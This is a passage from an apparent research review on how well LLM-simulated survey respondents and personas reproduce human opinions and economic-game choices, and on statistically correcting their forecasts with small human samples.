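The interviews contained little information about how people play games. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 search the transcripts, it found the answer stated or implied for 41% of survey questions, but found a basis for predicting a choice in a game in only 5.5% of cases. This is consistent with Zhang and Ma's finding that a persona helps most when it contains answers to similar questions.

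### Optimism in the Stanford data

The study also tested whether simulated respondents think too well of others, using questions about whether people are trustworthy, fair and helpful. On a scale from −1 to 1, the real participants averaged −0.16. Simulated respondents averaged −0.02 with demographic personas, 0.08 with self-written paragraphs, 0.12 with earlier survey answers and −0.05 with the combination. The interview personas came closest to the real participants, at −0.24, but rated others lower than the participants did.

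Four of the five personas therefore made people seem more trusting than they are, which supports the Columbia mega-study's result with a different model and panel. More data did not reliably reduce this optimism, since the survey answers produced the most trusting simulated respondents. But every version expressed less confidence in 13 institutions than people did, and none was noticeably more confident in science.

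### Training on human answers

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights, on the same interviews and surveys. They trained it on some participants' answers to the target questions and tested it on the others. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0% to 75.2% and closed a median of 69% of the gap across the eight distortions. When they trained it with only demographic facts about each person, its accuracy was 62.2% and the median share of the gap closed was 28%, so most of the benefit depended on detailed data about individuals.

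Fine-tuning did not make the model play the games as people do. It scored 0.044 on the hyper-rationality index, about the same as before, but now because it was too generous. It sent 90% of the money in the trust game and contributed 90% in the public goods game, both far more than people did. The index ignores the excess in the public goods game, where contributing is not the best-paying choice, but counts the excess in the trust game, where sending money pays. The trust game therefore accounts for the whole score ((0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 5 = 0.044).

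After fine-tuning, the simulated effects were a median of 1.0 times the size of the human effects, but the ratio ranged from 0 to 2 across individual experiments. The fine-tuning data also included other people's answers from the same five experiments, so anyone who wanted to repeat this result would first have to run the experiment with people.

Centaur is a better test of whether training on human behaviour carries over to new tasks. Its developers, who include Binz, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on an earlier, smaller version of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's behaviour better on experiments outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This gain is larger than the loss they found from ordinary post-training.

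Centaur's results are weaker outside psychology experiments. On *SimBench*, which includes many opinion surveys, it scored 8.5 out of 100, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version of the same base model. It kept the base model's ability to represent divided opinion but did not gain the ordinary version's skill at predicting agreement. It did no better than GPT-4.1 in the mega-study. Centaur may be the better choice for a laboratory task about learning or risk, but there is little reason to prefer it for forecasting what consumers think of a product.

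Training on surveys can also reduce the variety of answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that one model fine-tuned on the World Values Survey gave the same answer every time to a question on which people's answers varied considerably.

### Personas with measured biases

If interviews reveal little about how people behave in games, a persona might work better when built from measurements of that behaviour. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) built personas this way, using data on 1,000 Americans who had made choices for real money. Those choices were used to score each person on 21 measures, such as altruism, patience, risk aversion and willingness to punish. Each simulated respondent received one person's scores, along with age, gender, country and the result of a short reasoning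 test.

The respondents then played the ultimatum game with 100 coins. Without personas, all three models accepted almost any offer above 20 coins, which is close to the payoff-maximising rule of accepting every offer. People reject low offers much more often. The table shows how much the personas reduced the difference between simulated and human behaviour.

| | Accepting or rejecting, 6 measures | Accepting or rejecting, 21 measures | Making offers, 6 measures | Making offers, 21 measures |
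|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 69% | 15% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36% | 58% | 14% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 24% | 33% | 23% |

The improvement was much larger for responding than for proposing. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that a responder only has to judge whether an offer is fair, which the measures describe quite directly, whereas a proposer has to predict another person's reaction. More information did not always help, as Gemini rejected too many offers when given the full list, possibly because it applied the list too literally.

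These are among the best results for any remedy against payoff-maximising behaviour, but they come from one game. A persona that describes someone as willing to punish unfairness nearly states how that person will respond to a low offer. The privacy personas written for a particular test had the same weakness. The measures came from different people than those who played the game, so the study shows that the simulated group became more realistic, but not that any simulated individual did. The researchers also did not test a persona with only the demographic facts, so it is unclear how much the measured biases added.

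Giving a model general instructions to behave like a human takes far fewer resources but has achieved less. The mega-study's digital twins were hyper-rational even though they were told to account for human limitations, and the bounded-rationality prompt for privacy decisions produced small, inconsistent gains.

### Correcting a forecast with a small human sample

A researcher can also leave the simulation as it is and correct its results. Prediction-powered inference does this by putting the same question to a small random sample of people and comparing their answers with those of their own digital twins. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, use a version with an adjustable weight. For a simple percentage, it works like this:

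corrected share = human share + weight × (share among all twins − share among the sampled people's twins)

Suppose a company has twins of 10,000 customers, and 60% of the twins answer yes when asked if they would ride in a driverless taxi. The company then asks 100 of the real customers, chosen at random, and 40% say yes, compared with 58% of their twins. The twins therefore overstate customers' willingness to ride by about 18 points. The 58% is also two points below the figure for all the twins, which hints that the sampled customers happen to be slightly warier than average.

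With a weight of 1, the corrected share is 40 + (60 − 58), or 42%. That is the same as taking the twins' 60% and subtracting the 18-point error. But a weight of 1 trusts the twins to know which customers are wary, and they may not. In this example, where the twins' answers vary as much as people's, the variance of the estimate compared with using the 100 people alone is:

relative variance = 1 + weight² − 2 × weight × correlation

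The correlation here is between people's answers and their own twins' answers. The variance is lowest when the weight equals this correlation. In the mega-study the average correlation was about 0.2, which gives these results.

| Weight on the twins | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | 40.0% | 4.9 points |
| 0.2 | 40.4% | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 42.0% | 6.2 points |

The human sample removes the optimism from all three estimates, including the one that ignores the twins. The twins only add precision, and with a correlation of 0.2 they add very little, since 96 people with twins are as informative as 100 people without. If the correlation were 0.8, 36 people with twins would be enough.

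The gains in real data are similarly small. Ye and Yoganarasimhan applied the method to Toubia and colleagues' panel and to a large American election survey. With the same number of people for every question, the method reduced the average squared error by 3.6% in the panel and 1.5% in the election survey. The best weight was zero for 26 of the panel's 68 questions, which means the twins' answers did not help with those questions.

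The researchers gained more by moving human respondents to the questions where the simulation helps least. They assigned people to each question in proportion to the square root of the variance that remains after the correction, so a question with four times as much remaining variance as another gets twice as many people. Together, this allocation and the correction reduced the squared error by 11.4% in the panel and 10.5% in the election survey, which is equivalent to needing about one in ten fewer respondents.

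### When the correction fails

Measuring the twins' error once and subtracting it from their answers to later questions is risky, though it would be much cheaper. The mega-study's results on hidden fees show why. People rated the fairness of a delivery fee for tickets at 2.56 out of 7, and their twins rated it at 3.61, which is 1.05 too high. People rated a toll transponder fee on a rental car at 4.15, and their twins rated it at 3.27. Subtracting 1.05 from the twins' rating would lower it to 2.22 and increase the error from 0.88 to 1.93, because the rating was already too low.

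These two questions had the same subject, scale and kind of respondents, so a correction is unlikely to be safer for a question about a new technology. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a test in which a simulation came within about four points of the public on a familiar political question but missed by 9.8 to 18.2 points on new questions about immigration. The error on the familiar question would have been a poor guide to the errors on the new ones. Ye and Yoganarasimhan can predict roughly how much a simulation will help from a question's wording, but they use this to decide how many people to ask, and they still ask some people every question.

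A correction can also be accurate on average but wrong for particular groups. Tigre and Souto describe a study in which correcting the results for the whole population reduced the error for non-Hispanic white respondents by 45% but increased it for women by 59%. If twins overstate young people's interest in a product by 20 points and are accurate about older people, subtracting the average error of 10 points from both leaves each group's estimate off by 10 points.

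The human sample has to be representative too. If people who dislike a technology are less likely to answer a survey about it, the sample will be too favourable, and comparing it with the twins cannot reveal this. Tigre and Souto simulated a case in which whether people responded depended on what their answer would be. Their correction method produced ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but they did so at most 0.2% of the time.
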